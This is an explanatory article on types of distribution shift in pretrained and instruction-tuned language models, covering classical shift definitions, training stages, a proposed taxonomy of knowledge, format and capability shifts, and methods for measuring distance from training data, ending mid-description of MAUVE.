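# Types of distribution shift in pretrained and instruction-tuned language models

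## What distribution shift is, and how language models are trained

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Most deployed machine-learning systems eventually encounter it. A spam filter works until spammers change their wording, and a shop's recommender that did well before Christmas keeps offering Santa hats long afterward. Much of the vocabulary for such failures comes from work on classifiers, programs that pick one label from a short fixed list. That vocabulary is harder to apply to language models, which produce text a piece at a time. They may fail because the question needs facts they never learned, the task comes in an unfamiliar form, or the task is too hard.

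### The assumption that training and test data share a distribution

A data distribution specifies how likely each possible example is. Write x for an input and y for the right answer to it, usually called the label. At a software helpdesk, x might be the text of a support ticket and y either "urgent" or "not urgent". The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of every such pair, and it factors in two ways:

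p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely each answer is given the input. In the other factorisation, p(y) is how common each answer is overall, and p(x|y) is how likely each input is when the answer is y.

The usual way to test a model is to split a dataset at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest. Both parts then come from the same distribution, so the test only estimates how the model will do on more data from that distribution. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) write in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers, that this was the normal test in natural language processing (NLP) for decades. They also cite several studies in which models with excellent scores on random splits did badly when the test text differed from the training text in genre, length or phrasing.

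Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift generally as p_train(x, y) ≠ p_test(x, y). This definition is too broad to be useful by itself. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning shows why with an extreme case in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs, and the "cat" and "dog" labels are swapped while the distribution of pictures stays the same. Nobody could detect the change from the unlabelled pictures. Any method that detects or repairs a shift therefore has to assume that some part of the distribution stayed the same, and the classical types of shift differ in which part that is.

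### Covariate, label and concept shift

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the right answer to each input alone ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable):

p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), while p_train(y|x) = p_test(y|x)

The textbook describes a startup its authors once advised, which was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but it could do so by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption, and real patients would not differ from healthy people in those ways.

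Covariate shift can lower the accuracy of even a model that has learned the rule perfectly. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe a case with a single numerical input, where the probability of a positive label is 1/(1 + exp(−x/0.2)). The label is close to certain everywhere except near zero. The training inputs form two clusters around −2 and 2, each with variance 0.5, and the test inputs form the same clusters around −1 and 1. About 2% of the training inputs fall within 0.5 of zero, against about 22% of the test inputs. The rule is the same in both sets, but the test set has many more inputs whose labels are uncertain.

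Label shift is a change in how common the answers are, with the inputs belonging to each answer unchanged:

p_train(y) ≠ p_test(y), while p_train(x|y) = p_test(x|y)

A flu epidemic is the natural example. More patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as it did last month.

Concept shift is a change in the right answer to the same input:

p_train(y|x) ≠ p_test(y|x)

Diagnostic criteria for mental illness are revised, job titles change meaning, and the word for a soft drink varies by region in the United States.

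Which assumption is reasonable depends largely on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Moreno-Torres and colleagues restrict covariate shift to problems where the input determines the label, such as card fraud detection, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They restrict label shift (which they call prior probability shift) to problems where the label produces the input, such as medical diagnosis, where a disease produces symptoms.

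Back to the helpdesk for some arithmetic. Suppose a certain word, say "outage", appears in 90% of urgent tickets and in 10% of the others. At first 10% of tickets are urgent. Then the company has a bad quarter and the figure rises to 40%. For every 1,000 tickets, the counts are:

| Kind of ticket | When 10% are urgent | When 40% are urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, with the word | 90 | 360 |
| Urgent, without the word | 10 | 40 |
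| Not urgent, with the word | 90 | 60 |
| Not urgent, without the word | 810 | 540 |

Before the change, 180 tickets contain the word and 90 of those are urgent, so a ticket with the word has a 50% chance of being urgent. Afterwards, 420 contain it and 360 of those are urgent, or about 86%, even though customers use the word just as they did before. A model trained on the earlier tickets will still put the chance at 50%.

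In this example, p(y|x) changed even though nobody redefined "urgent". This follows from the definition of label shift, and a table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) marks p(y|x) as changing under both label shift and concept shift. A change in p(y|x) is therefore not enough to establish concept shift. For problems where the label produces the input, Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift as a change in p(x|y) while p(y) stays constant. At the helpdesk, that would mean a change in which tickets count as urgent, for instance because the company decides to treat billing complaints as urgent.

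The distinction matters because the repairs differ. For label shift, Dive into Deep Learning weights each training example by p_test(y)/p_train(y). Urgent tickets get a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and the others get 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The odds that a ticket with the word is urgent, which were even, become 4 to 2/3, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. Finding the new rate of urgent tickets doesn't require new labels. The share of tickets with the word has risen from 18% to 42%, so if r is the new urgent rate, then 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.42, which gives r = 0.4.

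But that calculation assumes label shift. An analyst who assumed covariate shift would keep the 50% unchanged and conclude from the same jump (18% to 42%) that about 22% of tickets are now urgent, not 40%. The unlabelled tickets fit both assumptions equally well, so the analyst needs some hand-labelled tickets, or outside knowledge of what changed, to choose between them.

For covariate shift, the weights are p_test(x)/p_train(x), which the textbook estimates by training a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. This fails for a test input that had no chance of appearing in training, because its weight would be infinite. Concept shift has no comparable method. An abrupt change in definitions requires collecting new labels and retraining, though regular updates on recent data may be enough if the definitions drift slowly.

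A single shift can also be both a covariate shift and a label shift. This can happen when every input has exactly one right answer, because p(y|x) is then always 0 or 1 and does not change when some answers become more common. Many factual questions are like this. For example, the capital of France is Paris no matter how often people ask about it.

### Two meanings of "label shift"

The terminology has long been inconsistent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found papers that called the same basic problem "concept drift", "changing environments", "contrast mining" and "fracture points", among other names. They also found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in p(y|x), which most definitions hold fixed.

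Definitions of "label shift" conflict in writing about language models. Hupkes and colleagues use the term for the case where p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes, which they note others call concept shift. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. The conflict arises because they split p(x, y) only into p(x) and p(y|x), so a change in p(y) has no category of its own. The helpdesk example, where both p(x) and p(y|x) change, would count as "full shift", a category that also includes changes as drastic as a switch to another language.

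The other usage is more common. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) defines label shift as a change in p(y) with p(x|y) preserved, as do *Dive into Deep Learning* and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a large survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026). The survey uses "concept shift" only for changes in p(y|x), which *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also calls concept shift and writes as "Y|X shift". From here on, label shift means a change in p(y) with p(x|y) fixed, and concept shift means a change in the right answer to the same input, even where a cited paper uses different terms.

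### The stages of training

The formulas above use a single p_train, but a language model has several training distributions because it is trained in stages, each with its own data. Hupkes and colleagues therefore write separate distributions for pretraining, later training and testing, and point out that the types of shift can describe the relation between any two of them.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. Because the correct token is already in the text, no one has to label the data, and the corpus can be enormous. The result is a base model, which is trained to continue text rather than to answer questions.

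Many developers do not publish their training data, so it is often hard to find out how large it is. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) is an exception. It describes six language models that were released with their pretraining data and training logs. The largest has 375 billion parameters and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Four smaller models were trained on about 22 trillion tokens each, and the smallest on about 5 trillion. Other programs generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining corpus, so it is far from a plain sample of human writing.

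The team then ran mid-training, which keeps the next-token objective but switches to more carefully chosen data. For the largest model, this stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens. The team also trained on longer texts, extending the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, in steps from 32,000 tokens to 512,000.

Instruction tuning trains a base model to respond to requests. The data are demonstrations, each pairing an instruction with a good response, and the model learns to produce the response. Many papers call this supervised fine-tuning. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 330 billion tokens of this data and two of the smaller ones on 250 billion, roughly 1% to 2% of each model's pretraining tokens.

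In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Yang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as fine-tuning the model on demonstrations, then training a separate reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, and then training the language model to score highly on the reward model. Their survey cites experiments by Kirk and colleagues in which the full procedure generalised better to new inputs than fine-tuning alone, especially when test data differed a lot from training data.

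Reinforcement learning needs a supply of tasks and a way to score attempts, so a count of corpus tokens does not measure it well. For tasks with a checkable outcome, a program called a verifier can do the scoring. The K2 Team trained separate copies of the largest model on search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with abstention, then merged the copies into one. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days for the largest model, and supervised fine-tuning took 8.6 days.

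The training stages are less distinct than their names suggest. For its largest model, *K2-Horizon* ran reinforcement learning before supervised fine-tuning, the reverse of the order in RLHF, and used the fine-tuning to fix remaining gaps, including unfamiliar formats in the software through which the model operates tools. Instruction data also appear much earlier. The released pretraining data include a 159-gigabyte set of instruction-following and similar material, under 1% of the total by size, and the mid-training data include records of multi-step tasks in the chat format. A base model of this sort has only ever predicted the next token, but some of those tokens were answers to instructions, so a question-and-answer layout is not new to it.

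### Prompts, perplexity and probes

A prompt is the text a user or a program gives the model to respond to. It may contain only the request (zero-shot) or include a few worked examples before the request (few-shot). The examples can change the model's output considerably without changing its parameters.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

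perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Hupkes and colleagues report that the best per-word perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, fell from well above 100 in the mid-1990s to 20.5 in 2020.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing the text. A researcher records the activations for examples whose answers are known, such as true and false statements, then trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it when writing its answer.

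## Three kinds of shift in language models, compared with the classical kinds

Covariate, label and concept shift are defined by which part of p(x, y) changed. Someone with a failing language model usually needs to know something more practical: whether to supply a missing fact, reword the request or break the task into smaller pieces. These repairs correspond roughly to knowledge-boundary shift, task-format shift and capability-limit shift, respectively. The shift names are working labels that no standard taxonomy uses, and researchers mostly study the three failures in separate literatures.

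### One question changed three ways

Take "What is the capital of France?", which practically any language model answers correctly.

A question about who was mayor of a Burgundy village of 300 people in 1911 has the same form and still takes a single step, but the model may never have seen the name, or may have seen it once and be unable to retrieve it. A model that cannot search the web also lacks the information to answer a question about yesterday's by-election.

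Another prompt could still ask for the capital of France but require the answer in an invented notation, such as {France|cap:Paris}, after describing the rule in one sentence. The fact is easy to recall and the task requires almost no computation, so if the model fails, the unfamiliar notation is the likely reason.

A final example is a request for the total number of letters in the names of the capitals of all 27 European Union members. The request is in plain English and each capital is easy to recall, but the model has to recall all 27 names, count the letters in each and keep a running total, and a single error makes the answer wrong.

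Changing only one thing takes some care. Asking for "Paris" as the alphabet positions of its letters, 16-1-18-9-19, changes the form but also adds five letter-to-number conversions, so a failure could come from either change.

For a definition, write facts(x) for the facts an input requires, form(x) for the way it poses the task and wants the answer, and steps(x) for the computation it requires. For a model M, let K be the facts that M can retrieve when someone asks for them plainly. Let C be the computations that M carries out reliably when the facts and the form give it no trouble. Then:

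- **Knowledge-boundary shift:** more of the inputs in use have facts(x) outside K.
- **Task-format shift:** more of the inputs have a form(x) that is rare in the training data, although facts(x) lies inside K and steps(x) inside C.
- **Capability-limit shift:** more of the inputs have steps(x) outside C, although facts(x) lies inside K and the form is familiar.

"Reliably" needs a threshold, such as nine correct attempts out of ten, and a stricter threshold makes C smaller. The definitions describe the pure cases, but an input can fail in two ways at once.

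A shift is a change in a whole population of inputs, so one wrong answer is not a shift. Suppose 2% of a developer's test questions need facts outside K, but 30% of customers' questions do. If the model correctly answers 10% of those questions and 95% of the rest, its accuracy falls from about 93% on the test to just under 70% with customers, even though neither the model nor the right answer to any question has changed.

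### What depends on the data and what depends on the model

The classical kinds of shift are differences between two data distributions, so an analyst with both datasets can look for them without running a model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) provides an example. The experiment needed inputs that were certainly out-of-distribution, which are hard to find for a model pretrained on a huge corpus. It therefore used a small model trained on TinyStories, a corpus of stories generated by GPT-4, and put a single typo into some of the words in the test stories. GPT-4's stories contain practically no typos, so the altered stories were unlike anything in the model's training data. The same stories would not be unusual for a model trained on web text, where typos are common. The training corpora fully explain this difference, so an analyst could predict it without testing either model.

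Knowledge boundaries and capability limits also depend on the model. If a small model and a large one are trained on the same corpus, p_train is identical for both, but the large model may be able to recall a mayor's name that appears twice in the corpus when the small one cannot. The question is then inside only the large model's knowledge boundary, and comparing p_train with p_test cannot reveal that. The same is true of the 27 capitals example, where a model that writes out its intermediate counts may succeed and one that must reply with a single number may not.

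Task-format shift is closer to the classical kinds because whether a layout is common in the training data is a property of the data. The model matters only in that it must be able to recall the facts and carry out the steps the task requires.

The classical framework can accommodate some of this. Hupkes and colleagues describe experiments as splitting data by some property, which can depend on the model, such as how quickly the model learned each example. One could similarly split questions by whether a given model can retrieve the answer. The resulting distributions are ordinary, but they have to be redefined for every model.

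### Mapping the three kinds onto the classical ones

These kinds of shift do not map one to one onto the classical kinds. Knowledge-boundary shift covers two cases that have separate classical names, and three quite different failures all count as covariate shift.

| What changes | Nearest classical kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More questions about obscure facts (knowledge boundary) | Covariate shift | The mix of questions changes; the right answers do not |
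| A fact in the world (knowledge boundary) | Concept shift | The same question has a new right answer |
| The form of a familiar task (task format) | Covariate shift, if x includes the instruction | The wording or layout is new; the instruction still fixes the answer |
| More hard instances of a familiar task (capability limit) | Covariate shift that the model fails to extrapolate across | The same rule gives the answers to short and long instances |
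| The frequency of each answer in a short fixed list | Label shift | The answers become more or less common; the inputs that go with each stay the same |

Yang and colleagues illustrate a changed fact with the question "Which team does Messi play for?" A model trained before 2023 may give Paris Saint-Germain a higher probability than Inter Miami. The model has no answer to the question about the Burgundy mayor, but it has an answer about Messi that used to be right. A confident reply is therefore weak evidence that a fact lies inside the boundary.

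The covariate shifts for obscure facts and hard instances also differ in an important way. A short impossibility proof in *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, helps show the difference. Suppose a set of inputs, A, never occurs in training but does occur in use, and nothing constrains the right answers on A. Then two possible worlds can have the same answers outside A and opposite answers on A, yet produce identical training data. A learner that sees only this data builds the same model in both worlds, so it must be wrong on A in at least one of them.

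The mayor's name fits the proof well if the corpus never mentions it. In one world the mayor was a Dupont and in the other a Martin, and no amount of skill with the remaining text settles which. (If the corpus does mention the name, the proof no longer applies, and the failure is one of learning or retrieval.)

Long sums are an exception, because the rules of addition determine the sum of forty numbers just as they determine the sum of four, so the answers on the unseen inputs are constrained. This assumes that the same rule holds for long lists, since short sums alone are also compatible with a rule that changes at forty. Under that assumption, the training data contain enough information to determine the answer, and the shortcoming is the model's. Better training or a better procedure might therefore fix the long sum, whereas a missing fact has to come from outside. Both cases are covariate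 shift, so the label doesn't distinguish them.

### Where label shift survives

Label shift applies only when answers recur often enough to have meaningful frequencies. The same essay or computer program hardly ever occurs twice, so p(y) is not very informative for open-ended text. The definition is useful when the model chooses from a short list of answers.

Multiple-choice tests are the obvious example of label shift. Suppose that in training the first of four options was correct 40% of the time and each of the others 20%, and that a new test shuffles the options so that each is correct 25% of the time. The change doesn't affect questions the model can answer outright. But suppose the model has narrowed the answer to the first and third options, and the content of the question favours the third by 3 to 2. A model that has learned the training frequencies starts with odds of 2 to 1 for the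 first. Together these give odds of 4 to 3 for the first option, so the model picks it and is right 40% of the time instead of 60%. Label shift of this sort therefore lowers accuracy mostly on questions the model lacks the knowledge or ability to answer outright, and a drop in accuracy may be due to both the shift and that lack.

Label shift can also occur in classification by few-shot prompt, because the worked examples act as a tiny training set. If four of the five example tickets at the helpdesk are urgent but only 10% of real tickets are, the examples overrepresent urgent tickets. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which few-shot prompting was vulnerable to label shift between the examples and the test data. Those experiments used multimodal models, which take images as well as text, so they don't establish how large the effect is for text alone.

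A change in the frequency of answer words is label shift only if p(x|y) stays the same. Chiang and Yogatama (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning with a Pelican Soup Framework*, list three differences between pretraining text and a few-shot prompt. The prompt's layout is unusual, its answer words (which they call verbalizers) appear far more often than in ordinary text, and it may give those words a meaning they never had in training. The second difference is not label shift, because p(x|y) changes too. The text before "positive" on a web page is rarely a film review to be labeled.

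### Writing the task into the prompt

In the table, a new form counts as covariate shift only if x includes the instruction. This condition is based on Hupkes and colleagues' argument that a change in p(y|x) can become a change in the input.

Their example was "it doesn't run", a complaint about software and praise for mascara. Let d be the kind of product. If a classifier sees only the phrase x, then

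p(y|x) = Σ_d p(y|x, d) · p(d|x)

Suppose software reviews make up 90% of the reviews containing the phrase in training but only 20% in use. The probability that the phrase is a complaint drops from 0.9 to 0.2, which is a large concept shift. Only p(d|x) has changed, because the phrase still means the same thing within each kind of review. If each input starts with "software review" or "mascara review", p(y|x, d) is the same in training and in use. That leaves a covariate shift, or no shift if both kinds of review are equally well represented in both sets.

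Prompts do the same for whole tasks. A rude sentence might get the label "negative" when the task is to judge sentiment and "positive" when it is to detect toxicity. Without an instruction, the same input has contradictory labels, and Hupkes and colleagues point out that it is unclear what a good model should do. Stating the task in the prompt removes the contradiction, and the model can handle the change of task without further training. This explains why concept shift is a less constant worry for people who prompt language models than for people who maintain classifiers.

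It works only to the extent that the prompt contains what the right answer depends on. For example, the instruction might be "Rate the priority of this ticket from 1 to 5." Some companies use 1 for the most urgent tickets, and others use 5. If most of the training examples followed the first convention and the helpdesk follows the second, there is still concept shift, because the same full input, including the instruction, has a different right answer. Adding "5 is the most urgent" to the prompt removes the shift. Zhao puts cases like this under "semantic shift", which covers changes in an instruction or mechanism that may not be clearly visible in the input.

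Another limit is that adding a date to a question can change how the shift is classified without helping the model answer. With "in 2024" added, "Which team does Messi play for?" becomes unambiguous and its answer never changes. By the argument above, the concept shift is now a covariate shift. But a model whose training ended in 2022 is no better able to answer the question than before.

The model also has to follow the instruction, and some instructions ask for unusual things. For a few-shot prompt, Chiang and Yogatama derive a bound on the average loss over T examples:

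average loss ≤ −(1/T) · log P

P is the probability, in the training text, of this pairing of answer words with meanings in this kind of document. The bound assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly and that its output is restricted to the answer words. If P is 1 in 10, the bound after four examples is 0.58. If P is 1 in 1,000, as it might be for a prompt that labels bad films "positive", the bound is 1.73. A coin toss between two labels has a loss of 0.69, so in the second case the bound is no better than guessing until the prompt has about ten examples. When the output is unrestricted, P must also include the probability that an answer word follows each input at all. Chiang and Yogatama argue that instruction tuning helps by making such documents more common in training.

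Real models have not learned their training distribution perfectly, so the numbers are only illustrative, but their direction is plausible. An instruction to swap the labels removes the concept shift in theory and introduces a task-format shift.

So far, y has been the right answer to a request. In a base model's training, y is the next token, which makes the classical kinds of shift hard to separate. Moving from novels to contracts changes how often the words "The party" appear, which changes p(x). It also makes those words more likely to be followed by "of the first part" than by "was over", which changes p(y|x). Hupkes and colleagues note that in language modelling a change in p(x) can directly change p(y|x) too, and they call a change in both a full shift. The same new text can therefore be a full shift for next-token prediction and a covariate shift for question answering.

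### Dividing by distribution or by task

Recent surveys have mostly kept the classical kinds for language models. Yang and colleagues define the usual three. Zhao adds semantic shift and subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of different groups change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses only covariate shift and a combined concept or semantic shift, which also includes classes absent from training.

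The argument for keeping these names is that each identifies what stayed the same, which affects the choice of repair. Zhao warns that the names are "diagnostic language, not guarantees", and that the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable. This warning is more about careless use of the names than about the division itself.

The weakness shows when the surveys discuss language models. Tamang and colleagues list under covariate shift both a model that doesn't recognise an entity or a medical abbreviation and a model that misreads the syntax of code or XML. Both fit the definition, but they need different fixes. A helpdesk model that has never seen a product's name needs the product manual, while one that misreads a new ticket template needs a clearer layout or a few examples. Tamang and colleagues concede that their two-way split may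 be "overly simplistic" in practice, because the shifts often occur together. That is a fair point, but a diagnosis can go wrong even when only one shift is present.

The alternative is to divide by what is unfamiliar about the task. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, use task, length and format. Their subject is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They hypothesise that its success depends on how far the test questions differ from the training data, "rather than" on the model's architecture or scale. They measure the difference, Δ, by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of examples. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the loss on each example lies between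 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B·Δ + B·√(log(1/δ)/(2n))

where n is the number of training examples. They then treat Δ as an increasing function of separate discrepancies in task, length and format.

Unlike the classical kinds, this predicts that performance should get worse as any of the three discrepancies grows. The bound only weakly supports this prediction. The loss can never exceed B, and once Δ reaches one half the right-hand side is at least B, so the bound excludes no possible loss. A test set containing only lengths absent from training has Δ = 1, whether its problems are one step longer or fifty. A model can also do well at any Δ without violating an upper bound. Evidence for a gradual decline must therefore come from experiments, and Zhao and colleagues ran theirs mainly on models trained from scratch on strings of letters.

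Their division also has no obvious place for facts. The tasks are operations such as rotating the alphabet by 13 places, so the model has no facts to look up, and the nearest thing to a missing fact is an unfamiliar string. A changed fact would increase Δ, which compares pairs of inputs and answers, but it isn't a change in task, length or format.

Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether capability limits are a separate kind. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) treats longer problems as a distribution shift. Its experiments used 50 templates built from GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, with clauses added so that each problem had more numbers to add up. Across the ten language models tested, accuracy fell as clauses were added, for both instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Zhao and colleagues hold that the long problems are hard because they are unlike the training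 data. On the capability-limit view, they would be hard even if they were common in the training data, because every extra number is another chance for error. The falling accuracy fits both views. Unless someone checks the training data, the shift is also what Hupkes and colleagues call an "assumed shift", meaning one that is plausible but unverified. To distinguish the two views, an experiment has to vary problem length independently of how common each length is in training.

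Shifts can be classified in more than one way at once. Hupkes and colleagues' taxonomy records each study's type of shift on one axis and its type of generalisation on another. The generalisation axis has headings for new combinations of familiar parts, new grammatical structures, tasks, languages, domains, and robustness to misleading patterns in the training data. These headings cover much of task-format and capability-limit shift, but none is for facts a model never learned. The closest is a subtype of domain generalisation in which the test data come from a different period than the training data, which would cover Messi's transfer but not the mayor in Burgundy.

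## Choosing the reference distribution and measuring distance from it

Whether a prompt is out-of-distribution depends on the body of data it is compared with, and a deployed language model has at least five that could serve as the reference. Two people who disagree about whether a failed prompt was out-of-distribution may be using different references, in which case naming the reference settles the dispute. Measuring the prompt's distance from the reference is harder, because developers often keep the data secret and the available measures detect some differences between texts much better than others.

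### Five candidates for the reference

The pretraining corpus is the reference for judging whether the model could have learned a fact, a language or a notation. It has no record of events after the knowledge cutoff, the date when collection stopped.

The instruction-tuning data are relevant to a narrower question, whether the model has been trained to respond to requests of this sort. Leaving a fact out of them is usually harmless as long as the pretraining corpus contains it.

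For reinforcement learning, the reference is the set of tasks and the rules for scoring them. This reference matters for which task the model performs on an input. For example, a model rewarded for fixing code may still fix code when the user only wanted a summary.

The worked examples in a prompt are a tiny reference distribution that can change with every request. They help show whether the model had a relevant pattern to follow.

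The final possible reference is the traffic or benchmark used to approve the model. These inputs have no bearing on what the model learned, but the accuracy figure in the approval document was measured on them. That figure becomes less relevant as real inputs drift away from them, even if the model handles the new inputs well.

Suppose the helpdesk uses an instruction-tuned model to mark tickets as urgent or not urgent, with five worked examples in the prompt. One morning a ticket arrives that is just a forty-line error log from a common web server, with no greeting and no question. Whether it is familiar depends on the reference:

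| Reference | Is the log familiar? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Yes, programming forums are full of them | The model can probably interpret the log |
| Instruction-tuning data | Partly, since logs there usually come with a request to explain them | The model may explain the log and forget the label |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Yes, if they included debugging | The model may try to repair the fault |
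| Examples in the prompt | No, all five are polite paragraphs | A sixth example with a log in it may be enough |
| Tickets used for approval | No, customers wrote emails last year | The accuracy on file does not cover this ticket |

Two engineers can disagree about whether an input is out-of-distribution and both be right if they are using different reference distributions. The choice of reference should depend on the suspected failure. If the model seems to lack a fact, the pretraining corpus matters most. If the input has an unusual layout, the analyst should compare it with the tuning data and the examples in the prompt. For a suspected capability limit, the analyst needs to know how common long or complicated instances were at every stage of training, which few developers publish.

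### Shifts between stages, and shifts that nobody checked

Hupkes and colleagues record the reference of each experiment on its own axis, the "locus" of the shift, which is the pair of stages whose data differ. There are five loci:

- **Train–test:** a model with a single training stage faces test data unlike its training data.
- **Finetune train–test:** a pretrained model goes through fine-tuning, and the test data differ from the fine-tuning data.
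- **Pretrain–train:** the fine-tuning data differ from the pretraining data, but the test matches the fine-tuning data. Such experiments examine whether pretraining was a useful start for the new task.
- **Pretrain–test:** a pretrained model faces different test data, typically without further training.
- **Multiple loci:** shifts occur both between pretraining and training and between training and testing.

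The scheme classifies few-shot prompting of a base model as pretrain–test, with an empty training set. It therefore has no locus for a mismatch between the examples in a prompt and the input that follows them. It also has none for a mismatch between an approval test and later use, because neither is a training stage. Someone running a helpdesk would need to add loci for both mismatches.

In the 619 experiments that Hupkes and colleagues reviewed, most shifts were between training or fine-tuning data and test data, where researchers usually have both datasets. Most of the unverified "assumed shifts" were between pretraining and test data. Sometimes a shift merely seemed plausible on linguistic grounds. In other cases, the researchers could not see the training data, as with several tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, or they had the data but published no extensive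 analysis of it.

The share of assumed shifts grew over the five years before the review appeared in 2022, and its authors call this a step in the wrong direction. They attribute the trend mainly to large general-purpose corpora, which are often not public and are hard to analyse even when they are.

### Test items in the training data

A benchmark assumed to be shifted from the pretraining data may already be in that data, because benchmarks circulate on the web and crawlers collect them. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists leakage through pretraining among the problems that designers of out-of-distribution tests have to solve. A high score on leaked items may partly reflect recall. If the corpus is secret, outsiders can't rule this out or establish how unfamiliar the other items are.

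In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) deliberately leaked test questions into fine-tuning data. They picked 1,000 of the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, and paraphrased each one three times. They then mixed various combinations of exact copies and paraphrases into a fine-tuning set and trained Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, on it for two epochs (passes through the data).

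Accuracy on the leaked questions rose with the number of paraphrases, and exact copies raised it further. To put both on one scale, the team multiplied the number of epochs by each copy's similarity to the original question. Over two epochs, an exact copy counts as 2 "effective epochs", and a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.9 adds 1.8.

The team concluded that leakage at this model size probably has too small an effect to invalidate benchmark results, and they caution against dismissing a score entirely just because the training data are unknown. That is reasonable for the models they studied, but much larger models may memorise more from fewer repetitions, so the result is only weak reassurance about them.

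Anyone can search an open corpus for the test items. A word-for-word search finds exact copies but can miss paraphrases, so it helps to search for passages with similar meaning too. Analysts can also find subjects the corpus covers thinly, and developers can add data on them. The data released with K2-Horizon make these checks possible for a large, recent model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues noted in 2024 that such full access was becoming rarer, and argued that developers should disclose enough for others to rebuild the training data exactly.

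### Measuring how close one query is to a corpus

The method in *LMD3* estimates how densely the training data cover the region around a query. It starts by cutting the corpus into segments, about 50 words each in the pretraining experiments. An embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, then places every segment and the query as points in a space where texts with similar meanings should lie close together. For a query q and n segments x₁ to xₙ, the density is

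density(q) = (1/n) · Σ K(xᵢ, q)

The kernel K is a function that is large for nearby points and shrinks towards zero with distance. A Gaussian kernel is usually written as exp(−d²/(2h²)), where d is the distance between the two points. The bandwidth h determines how quickly a segment's contribution falls with distance. With h = 0.1, which the team used to detect leaked questions, a segment at distance 0.3 contributes about 0.01. With h = 0.5, the wider bandwidth they used for the pretraining corpus, the same segment contributes about 0.84.

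They applied this to Pythia 6.9B, a base model whose training corpus, the Deduplicated Pile, is public. They split the corpus into about 3.5 billion short segments, too many to compare with every query. So for each query they found the 1,000 nearest segments, added a random sample of 10,000 others, and combined the two densities in proportion to the share of the corpus each represents. The nearest segments together receive a weight of about one in 3.5 million, so the random sample dominates the combined density. For this reason, they also reported the two densities separately.

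For 10,000 segments taken from the corpus itself, perplexity fell clearly as the density of the nearest neighbours rose. When density was measured against a random sample instead, the trend was noisy and, if anything, slightly reversed, with texts in "denser" regions having higher perplexity. The team's explanation is that, in a space with many dimensions, a text that is fairly close to random texts on average is not close to any particular one.

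The results for other text were mixed. Perplexity fell as density rose for questions from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and responses. For MMLU questions, perplexity had no reliable relation to density (p = .95), although the correct answers became slightly less surprising as density rose. These pretraining results are also only correlations. A web page's cookie notice has thousands of near neighbours, but its text is formulaic and would be easy to predict even without them. The leakage experiment is better evidence of cause because the team changed the training data.

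For the pretraining experiments, *LMD3* counts a query as in-distribution only if it comes directly from the corpus. This rule needs no threshold, and anyone with the corpus can check it, but it is far too strict for diagnosing failures because nearly every real prompt would be out-of-distribution. A leaked question with two words changed would get the same label as a question on a subject the corpus never mentions. The density is a matter of degree, so it is more useful here, provided the analyst compares it with the densities of prompts the model handles well.

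The measured distances depend on how the analyst divides the text into segments. They would mean very little if the whole corpus were one segment or if every token were its own segment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of segment length may have affected their results.

### Comparing two sets of prompts with MAUVE

It is often more useful to compare whole sets of prompts, such as last year's tickets with this month's. MAUVE is a score for doing this. Pillutla and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human text, but it works for any two collections. The calculation goes as follows:

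1. Turn every text in both sets into a vector with an embedding model.
2. Group the vectors into clusters, so that similar texts share a cluster.
3. Count what share of each set falls in each cluster. Call the shares P for the first set and Q for the second.
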